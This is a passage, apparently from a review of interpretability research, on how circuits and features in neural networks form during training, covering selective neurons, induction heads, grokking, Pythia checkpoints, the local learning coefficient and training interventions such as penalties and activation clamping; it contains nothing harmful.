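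Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. In that network, a neuron's selectivity predicted well how much accuracy its worst-affected class lost when the neuron was removed, but it didn't predict the loss in overall accuracy.

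Redundancy is another reason to distrust the small averages. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed neurons in growing groups rather than one at a time. A later review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), interprets the results as a sign that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos saw a deeper limitation. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

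loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Each setting used 20 networks trained with different random seeds. With α = −1, the average selectivity of ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25% at α = 5.

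The penalty might have caused the networks to spread each class signal over several neurons, where a simple linear combination could recover it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these had also become less selective, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. For the most part, then, the networks had lost selectivity instead of spreading it across neurons.

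Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective neurons that they don't need. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured selectivity in each of the network's four modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last.

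They also repeated the ablations at different epochs. In the first three modules, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although the trend was less clear in one module. Removing random neurons did about the same damage at every epoch, and always more than removing selective ones, so selective neurons weren't the most important neurons in these modules even when they mattered most. In the last module, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones, and selective neurons remained important to the end of training.

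Finally, they penalised selectivity in the first three modules at different times:

| Penalty | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| α = −1 from the start | Little difference |
| α = −20 from the start, kept on | Clearly worse, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| α = −20 from the start, removed after four epochs | Worse at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
| α = −20 from any of epochs 1 to 5 onward | Close to normal |

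Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the earlier modules are left over from a period when the network needed them. They suspect that the network is nearly linear at the start of training, so late layers can pass on class signals from early ones as a crude shortcut. This fits their finding that early and late layers had similar representations in the first epochs and dissimilar ones afterwards. They leave open how early selectivity would help the rest of training.

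There is good evidence that these neurons are a remnant of early training, but weaker evidence that the network needed them. Accuracy recovered when the penalty on selectivity stopped after four epochs, so a network can miss the normal period of high selectivity and still catch up, perhaps by developing selectivity late. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also did harm, so part of the damage may come from adding any strong extra term to the loss of an untrained network. Most of the results would also fit if early selectivity were a by-product of the network starting out nearly linear.

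Short summaries of this case tend to claim more than the experiments showed. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that a model's performance improves if researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. That was true of ResNet18 with a moderate penalty, but ResNet20 didn't improve, and ResNet-50 got worse under a strong penalty from the start. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues calls the neurons a vestigial remnant without making an exception for the last module, where the network still uses them. The bed neuron was also in a late layer, the last convolutional one, so its importance for bedrooms is compatible with selective neurons being vestigial in earlier layers.

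### Doesn't training keep only what works?

A critic could answer that neural networks are less likely than animals to have useless traits, because every step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. On this view, a structure that survives millions of steps must be there because it lowers the loss, so a researcher who finds out what it does now has also found out why it exists.

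For some structures this is a good inference. An induction head works only if heads in two different layers have matching weights, which random initial weights are very unlikely to provide. It also improves predictions on ordinary text, which often repeats itself. Many training procedures include weight decay as well, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With a learning rate η and decay λ, a weight that makes no difference to the loss changes as

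wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0001, a weight changed only by weight decay halves about every 69,000 steps. If a structure persists for long enough under these conditions, something is probably maintaining it.

But the loss selects among directions in which all the weights move together, and many properties of the network change at once. Let q be any such property, such as the selectivity of one neuron. For a small step,

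change in L ≈ −η‖∇L‖²

change in q ≈ −η ∇q · ∇L

The property grows whenever changing the weights in the direction that lowers the loss also raises q, even if the property itself doesn't help lower the loss. By-products arise this way, and weight decay doesn't remove them if their weights also do something useful.

The gradient also depends on the weights at that moment. A change that helped at step 1,000 may be irrelevant at step 100,000, and once a structure no longer affects the loss, the gradient of the loss does not push the weights toward removing it. After training on the six sets of names in order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six mixed together. Distinguishing early names from late ones did not lower the loss on this data. The probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs, but stayed above the 50%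 expected from guessing. They suggest that the distinction persisted because removing it would not have lowered the loss.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss, but Leavitt and Morcos measured test accuracy. The critic could therefore say that ResNet18 kept its selective neurons because they helped on the training images, even though they hurt on new ones. ResNet-50 is a better counterexample. When Ranadive and colleagues began the penalty at epoch 5, accuracy stayed close to normal on the training images as well, so the network's remaining selectivity was largely unnecessary.

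Training may produce a structure for a reason other than its most obvious use. The induction heads in GPT-2 small help with the sentences about Mary and John, but nobody would infer that training produced them for that purpose. Their use on repeated text is a more plausible reason, but we can judge that because we know what kind of text the model learned from. The critic's inference works best when a researcher already knows a good deal about the training.

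### What other random seeds add

Models trained with different seeds still share their data, loss and architecture. If a structure appears in all of them, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. No test on a single model can show this.

A structure's recurrence across training runs doesn't show that it is useful. The early rise and fall of selectivity appeared consistently across ResNet-50 networks with different initial weights, but by-products and imprints of the data will also recur if the data and architecture that cause them stay the same. The runs may also share more than the researcher intended. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction separating early from late names was nearly the same in four independent runs with different names. They suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained Llama model that all four runs started from.

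Differences between seeds can also be misleading. Saphra and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the finished models formed distinct clusters that generalised differently. They thought the runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Only the intermediate checkpoints could distinguish between these explanations. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, while some others moved to the better one.

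Saphra also uses the variation between seeds as a natural experiment. If models differ only in their seed, and those with more of some structure consistently behave differently, the structure and the behaviour are probably linked. The method fails if the models vary too little. Across 25 BERT models, she and her colleagues found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical ability, although evidence from training later linked the two.

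## What does following a circuit through training add?

A finished model gives a researcher one set of weights. Saved checkpoints give a series of them, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and any test that works on the finished model also works on each of these:

rₜ = T(N, θₜ, x, u)

Plotting the result against training step t shows when a structure appeared, what else changed around the same time, and whether the structure later faded. This can distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions about the finished model. For example, ablating an attention head at an early checkpoint helps show whether it mattered then, even if it is useless by the end of training.

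### Comparing one checkpoint with the next

Attention heads and neurons are easy to follow through training because their positions in the network are fixed. Researchers can compare head 5.5 at one checkpoint with head 5.5 at the next, even if its function has changed. Features are harder to follow because they have to be matched across checkpoints. If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of two checkpoints, the two lists of features will be in different orders, and some of the differences will come from the autoencoders' random seeds. One solution is to pair the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity. Another is to train a single autoencoder on several checkpoints together, with a separate set of output directions for each checkpoint, so that entry 500 stands for the same feature throughout.

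Researchers must similarly choose whether to reuse a probe from an earlier checkpoint or fit a new one. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still there but its direction has changed.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how much of a change researchers can observe. The Pythia models, a family of open language models built for this kind of research, have 154 checkpoints each. Eleven cover the first 512 steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If a change took place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, only the checkpoint at 4.2 billion would fall within it.

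### The formation of induction heads

That window is where Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form. Their study followed 34 transformers through training. To track the behaviour as well as the heads, they defined an in-context learning score:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. Both losses depend on how good the model is in general, and subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the benefit of the additional context. The score is negative when the context helps. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, means that the correct token gets on average about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

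In models with more than one layer, the benefit of longer context was under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. It then stayed at that level for the rest of training and hardly depended on model size. The heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window. The training loss curve also had a small bump there, the only place where it stopped flattening and steepened. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never gained much from longer context.

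Olsson and colleagues looked for mundane explanations of the change. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay fell in the window when it happened, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through it too. The choice to compare loss at tokens 50 and 500 didn't matter much. Before the change, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, whereas after the change it kept improving beyond that point.

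They also compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The model got much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. The new error is better evidence of a copying mechanism than the improvement is, because such a mechanism would cause this kind of error, whereas many kinds of progress would help with a repeated name.

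Olsson and colleagues ablated the heads in small attention-only models at successive checkpoints. Almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is based on timing, with only 15 checkpoints per model.

Two abrupt changes are unlikely to line up by chance in so many models, but something else could have caused both. For example, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may learn at this point how to make layers work together through the residual stream, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context to form. To test for such a common cause, the researchers had to change the architecture and train new models.

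The score can also stay constant while the mechanism changes. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and later in training these losses fall to 2.7 and 2.3. The score is −0.4 both times, but the later model may need additional mechanisms to get from 2.7 to 2.3, because the 2.7 already includes the easy gains. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their claim better supported for the time of the change than for the end of training.

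### A circuit that grows before accuracy does

A network's behaviour can change abruptly even when the network changes gradually inside. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and their combined effect produced the sharp transition. The clearest example of gradual growth comes from a much smaller task, addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

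The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs for about 10,000 epochs. Then its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is called grokking.

The finished network adds by rotation. For a few whole numbers k, called key frequencies, let wₖ = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points:

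cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

Finally, the output matrices compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

This is 1 when c is correct, and the logit of c is roughly a weighted sum of these values over the key frequencies. The main network in the study used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, an answer 8 too high would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that answer would score about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

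Interventions on the finished network supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. In the MLP, ten directions carry the sines and cosines to the output. Without them the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Nanda and colleagues then used the finished circuit to measure its own development. At each checkpoint, they split the logits into a constant, a part K that varies with a + b at the five key frequencies, and a remainder R. Their two progress measures are

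restricted loss = loss when the network keeps only the constant and K

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs when the network loses K and keeps the rest

The restricted loss measures how well the circuit would do by itself, and the excluded loss measures how well the network fits its training pairs without the circuit. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should hardly affect it.

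| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses barely changed while the network was replacing one solution with another. To see how this can happen, suppose that on some test pair the circuit raises the correct answer's score by 4, while the remains of memorisation raise a wrong answer's score by 6. The network gets the pair wrong. Later the circuit contributes 8 and memorisation 1, so the network gets it right. Both contributions may have changed smoothly, but the answer flipped when the circuit's contribution overtook memorisation's.

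The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases, since the circuit performs the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires. These measurements alone can't establish that, and they don't explain why the network learned to add with sines and cosines rather than by another method.

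The measures also depend on knowing what the network eventually learned. Computing the restricted loss at epoch 2,000, for example, requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the trained network. Other tasks need other measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good indicator for modular addition is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while for modular multiplication it is how far the weights favour either sines or cosines. Although the circuit grew smoothly, Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the test loss would drop.

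### The same algorithm in different heads

In language models, a circuit may keep changing after it forms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), which had already been studied in GPT-2 small.

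In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover, copying the correct name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens. It abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9 was the main successor head for a long time, making the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on more strongly. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may partly explain this stability, but they didn't test it.

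They first worked out Pythia's IOI circuit at the end of training, to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. It has the same main steps as the circuit in GPT-2 small, from induction heads through S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers. The notable difference is in the heads that lower the logit of a name they attend to. In GPT-2 small these heads work against the correct answer, but in Pythia they mostly suppress the wrong name, which helps.

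Then they measured each step of the algorithm at earlier checkpoints:

importance = effect of ablating the heads in this step / effect of ablating all heads that could affect the next step

The effect is the change in the logit difference between the names. The ratio stayed above 70% for the heads that write directly to the output and was generally above 50% for the earlier steps. None of the ratios shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles, in this model or in larger ones up to 2.8 billion parameters.

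This is good evidence that the algorithm outlasted some of the heads that carried it out. But Tigges and colleagues tested only checkpoints where every type of head in the circuit had already appeared, so the test can't detect a different algorithm before that point. With ratios of 50%, other heads could also be contributing in some other way. When the researchers instead compared which components the circuits contained, they found more change, sometimes even late in training, and more in small models than in large ones. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm.

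The result affects which questions about origin are worth asking. "Why is head 4.6 a Name Mover?" can be answered at 10 billion tokens but no longer makes sense at 50 billion. "Why does the model move names at all?" applies at both checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that a statement about what one neuron detects is at the wrong level if the neurons involved keep changing.

The timing was also similar across model sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and Name Movers between 2 and 8 billion, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are needed to predict the training data. That order would be the same for every Pythia model because they share their data. But they also share their architecture and training setup, so the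 similar timing doesn't show which of these factors determines when the circuits form.

Comparing training runs with different seeds helps show how much the timing of learning depends on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that capabilities usually emerged at similar stages in different runs and representations developed similarly, but a few runs differed substantially. Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded the loss on a million held-out tokens in each of five runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens tended to occur at the same points in different runs.

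### Circuits that change jobs or fade

Heads can also change function during training. Barez and colleagues report that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) observed induction heads turning into function-vector heads. Function-vector heads write a vector that represents the task in the prompt, such as "give the opposite of this word", and they come to account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. Biderman and colleagues instead describe the study as showing that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. On either account, the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues saw forming with in-context learning needn't be what sustains it at the end of training.

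A researcher who looked only at the finished model might never connect a function-vector head with induction. Earlier checkpoints suggest that the head developed through induction, a simpler mechanism, but they don't rule out that it could have learned its final function directly if induction had never formed.

In some cases the behaviour itself disappears during training. Singh and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on artificial tasks that a model can solve either by using the examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by memorising the answers in its weights. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, the models first used the prompt and later switched to memorised answers, while the training loss was still falling. So a model can lose a behaviour it has learned even as its loss falls. How long in-context learning lasted depended on regularisation, a family of techniques that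 includes weight decay.

Barez and colleagues review studies in which features develop in a rough order. Features for particular tokens and surface statistics form first, and more abstract ones, including features that respond to the same idea in several languages, form later. A single feature typically starts as noisy activity with no clear meaning and gradually becomes coherent. Its direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has settled, so someone comparing two checkpoints could mistake the drift for one feature disappearing and another forming.

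### Changes that the average loss hides

The formation of induction heads affects so many predictions that it is visible in the training loss. Most changes are too small for that. If a skill i matters for a share pᵢ of the tokens, and the loss on those tokens is ℓᵢ, the average loss is

L = Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ

When a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops by 1, the average loss falls by only 0.001. If the model learns many such skills at different times, the average loss can look like it falls smoothly.

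A researcher who knows which skill to look for can measure it separately. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) developed a method, POLCA, for finding skills that nobody has named in advance. As Barez and colleagues explain it, the method splits changes in the loss on each example along a small number of directions in weight space in which most of the training takes place. To a first approximation, if a step moves the weights by Δθ and v₁, v₂ and so on are these directions, all at right angles and of length one, then

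change in ℓ(x) ≈ Σⱼ (∇ℓ(x) · vⱼ)(Δθ · vⱼ)

Each term in the sum is the part of the change due to movement along one direction, so two opposite changes that cancel in the total can show up separately. The researchers then grouped examples whose losses followed similar paths. These groups corresponded to concepts the model learned abruptly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth.

Some apparent breakthroughs come from the choice of measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that this explains many sudden abilities in large models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of completely correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the score jumps because it counts only perfect answers. The losses in POLCA are continuous, so this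 objection doesn't apply to them. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in internal representations, but that nobody can yet tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### The local learning coefficient

Progress measures for grokking require a description of the finished circuit. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, needs no such description, because it depends only on how the loss changes around the current weights. Take a point θ* where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, ignoring factors that change more slowly,

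V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the LLC. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2ε^½ and λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴ the volume is 2ε^¼ and λ = 1/4. The second minimum is flatter, and the volume shrinks more slowly. A direction in which the loss doesn't change at all adds nothing to λ, so the LLC measures roughly how many weights the current solution has to set precisely.

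Real networks have too many weights for researchers to calculate this directly, so they estimate it by taking noisy training steps that stay close to θ* and measuring how much the loss rises on average. During training the weights aren't usually at an exact minimum, which makes the estimate harder to interpret.

Most of the evidence for the LLC comes from its timing. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that its curve changed direction at points that matched known stages in the development of small transformers. Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated it for individual heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Barez and colleagues report that heads of the same type had similar values and similar curves over training, although the calculation used no information about head types. The method also led to the discovery of a circuit that nobody had described before, which handles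 common sequences of tokens even when other tokens come between them. This is an advantage over a score that can find only the kind of head it was designed for. But calculating the LLC for single heads takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. They also can't tell from λ what a head computes, so they have to work that out by other means.

### Precursors and common causes

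All of these studies observe training without altering it. Even the ablations change only a saved copy of the weights. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all claims that an internal change precedes a change in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers first analyse the finished mechanism, then search the saved checkpoints for signs of it.

Searching back through training for a precursor to a behaviour can easily turn up a coincidence. If a researcher tracks 1,000 internal quantities, and each makes one sudden jump at a random time, on average 20 of them will jump during the 2% of training just before the behaviour appears. A progress measure based on a mechanism, such as the restricted loss, is far less likely to change at that point by coincidence than a quantity picked from a long list. A stronger test would be to fix the measure and its threshold in advance, then predict when the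 behaviour will appear in a new run. Barez and colleagues know of no case of anyone using the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Researchers have tried to forecast which passages a model will memorise, but Biderman and colleagues still consider that an open problem.

Even a reliable precursor might not be a cause. Barez and colleagues mention two more cases in which the circuit came first. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that language models formed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before they improved on a grammar test, and Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance on those facts was still flat. If the circuit comes first, the improvement in behaviour can't have caused it to form. But suppose some general ability g grows during training, the circuit forms when g reaches 1, and the behaviour appears when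 g reaches 2. The circuit will come first in every run, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it. Running more seeds won't show whether it does, because a run in which g grows faster will reach both points earlier. To test whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, a researcher has to delay the circuit without slowing g, which takes a new training run.

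## What does changing the training process show?

Researchers test whether a behaviour depends on a circuit that forms before it by training new networks in which they block the circuit, delay it or make it easier to learn. If the behaviour still appears at the usual time without the circuit, it didn't depend on the circuit.

### Matched and forked runs

A training intervention changes one item in the chain from data to weights. If the item is the loss, the two runs are

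(D, L, N, θ₀, s) → θ

(D, L′, N, θ₀, s) → θ′

where D is the data, N the architecture, θ₀ the initial weights and s the order of the data. These are matched runs, because they share everything except the loss. The researcher tests both at regular steps and compares what forms and when.

A researcher can also fork a run by loading the checkpoint from step k and continuing training twice, with one factor differing between the two continuations. This shows whether the factor matters after step k, whereas matched runs show only whether it matters at some point in training. Ranadive and colleagues got information about timing by starting their penalty on class-selective neurons at different epochs.

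Both designs need controls, because one change can have several effects. For example, a researcher who stops training a model on repeated phrases also gives it fewer tokens to learn from. A third run that ignores the same number of randomly chosen tokens can separate the two effects.

Chance also affects when a circuit forms. Suppose it forms between steps 1,400 and 1,800 in ordinary runs, depending on the seed. If it forms at step 1,900 in a single run with changed training, we learn very little, but if it still hasn't formed by step 20,000, the change almost certainly delayed or prevented it.

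### Architecture: smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues tested whether a common cause, such as a new ability to combine attention layers, could explain why induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. They changed the architecture so that a single attention layer could do what normally takes two.

An ordinary induction head gets its information about the previous token from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues built this information into the keys instead:

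kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns during training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The resulting key is called a smeared key. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head with σ(α) = 0.1 gives "sat" a key that comes mostly from "cat", so the query at the second "cat" can match it directly. The values are unchanged, so the head still copies "sat".

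Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one or two layers, otherwise treating them like their ordinary small models, on about 10 billion tokens in the same order. If induction heads cause most of the gain in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the gain, and deeper ones might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did show the gain, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

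The one-layer result is good evidence against the common cause, since a model with one attention layer can't combine attention layers. It is less specific to induction heads, because smearing gives every head access to the previous token. A head could also use this access to attend to a surname that follows "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once and rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could still use other mechanisms as well, or switch to them later in training.

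### Loss: suppressing grammatical attention

BERT is a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may attend from "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another from "nests" to the verb "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training, it appeared abruptly, and shortly afterwards the model began to improve on BLiMP, a test of whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability.

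To find out whether the improvement depended on the attention structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers the pairs of words that an automatic parser marked as grammatically connected, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. Chen and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary BERT, using three seeds for each.

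A model trained with the structure suppressed throughout never developed the grammatical ability that BLiMP tests, and it ended with a higher loss on missing words than ordinary BERT. This is much stronger evidence that the ability depends on the structure than the order of events in normal training. If some general ability had produced both the structure and the BLiMP scores, blocking the structure should have left the scores largely intact.

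However, the penalty discourages BERT from attending to a word's grammatical neighbours for any reason, not just to represent grammar. The words most closely connected to "nests", for example, are also some of the best clues to its meaning. The experiment therefore shows that BERT needs to attend to grammatical neighbours to do well on BLiMP, but it doesn't show that the model uses this attention to parse sentences.

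The experiment may also explain why finished BERT models with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar. In the runs that promoted the structure, grammatical ability started to rise before the structure had finished developing, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold. If every normally trained model passes it, further differences won't matter, and finished models will show no correlation between the two even though the ability depends on the structure.

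More syntactic attention wasn't always better, either. Promoting it lowered the loss early in training but raised it later. Suppressing it brought forward a different drop in the loss, at around step 6,000, and the suppressed model briefly outperformed the other two. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model can learn more easily without it.

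They tested this by suppressing the structure with λ = 0.001 only at the start of training, then setting λ to zero at different steps, so each run is in effect a fork of the suppressed run. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, the model later developed syntactic attention and grammatical ability, and it still outperformed ordinary BERT at step 100,000. Results were worst when they lifted the penalty during the drop at around step 6,000. Suppressing the structure beyond that point did lasting damage and kept it from forming properly later.

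According to the paper's abstract, brief suppression improves the model, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training. The harm from longer suppression is more informative about the structure's origin, because it suggests that the structure forms easily only during a limited period.

### Activations: clamping parts of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) set activations directly at every step of training, rather than using a penalty, which only discourages an attention pattern. Gradient descent can't change these "clamped" activations, so it trains the rest of the network to work with them.

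The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs. Each input consisted of two handwritten characters with labels, followed by one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to take the answer from the context. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

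Singh and colleagues wanted to know why the drop was so late and so sudden. They suspected that several parts of the circuit had to develop together, and illustrated this with a simple model, shown here with single numbers in place of their vectors. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts, with the loss

½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

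If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Each part improves slowly because the other two are still weak, and the loss stays on a plateau until all three have grown. If we clamp c at 1, the rate starts at about 0.1. If we clamp both b and c at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and there is no plateau, because a rises quickly from the beginning and slows only as it approaches 1.

They looked for parts of the real network that would learn smoothly in this way once everything else was clamped. They kept only one second-layer head so that other induction heads couldn't confound the result.

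| What they clamped | How the loss fell |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole contribution of the first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth from the start |
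| The first layer and matching, so that attention always went to the correct label | Smooth from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: transferring information about the previous token in the first layer, matching queries to keys in the second, and copying the label. Researchers had previously focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

The data also affected the parts differently. Adding more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network, and without clamping it would have been hard to tell that the reasons were different.

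Checkpoints from a normal training run gave a less clear answer. At each checkpoint, Singh and colleagues replaced the head's attention with perfect attention to the correct label and measured the loss. Copying still seemed to improve abruptly, because it had been learned alongside a matching part that didn't yet work. They had to clamp the matching during training to see that copying can develop smoothly by itself.

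However, a clamp can also change the task for the rest of the network. Clamping one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference to learning, but clamping all eight slowed it severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying. When they fixed the first layer's weights to those of a trained network, the second layer learned much faster if that network had started from the same seed, apparently because it could more easily find where the first layer wrote its output. This is why they clamped activations instead of weights.

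The trained network's induction heads were redundant, since removing any one of them barely affected accuracy. To study this redundancy, the researchers also trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads eventually learned the task this way, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore weren't necessary for this task, but they made learning faster, which may be why training produces several. Removing heads from the finished network couldn't have shown this.

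The experiments explain the timing in a network small enough to train on a laptop, on a task that rewards only the use of context. Singh and colleagues say they chose this small scale partly because of limited computing power and partly to study the mechanism in depth. In a network trained on ordinary text, previous-token heads may develop early because they have other uses, so the first layer might not cause the same delay.

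### Data: bursts and repeated phrases

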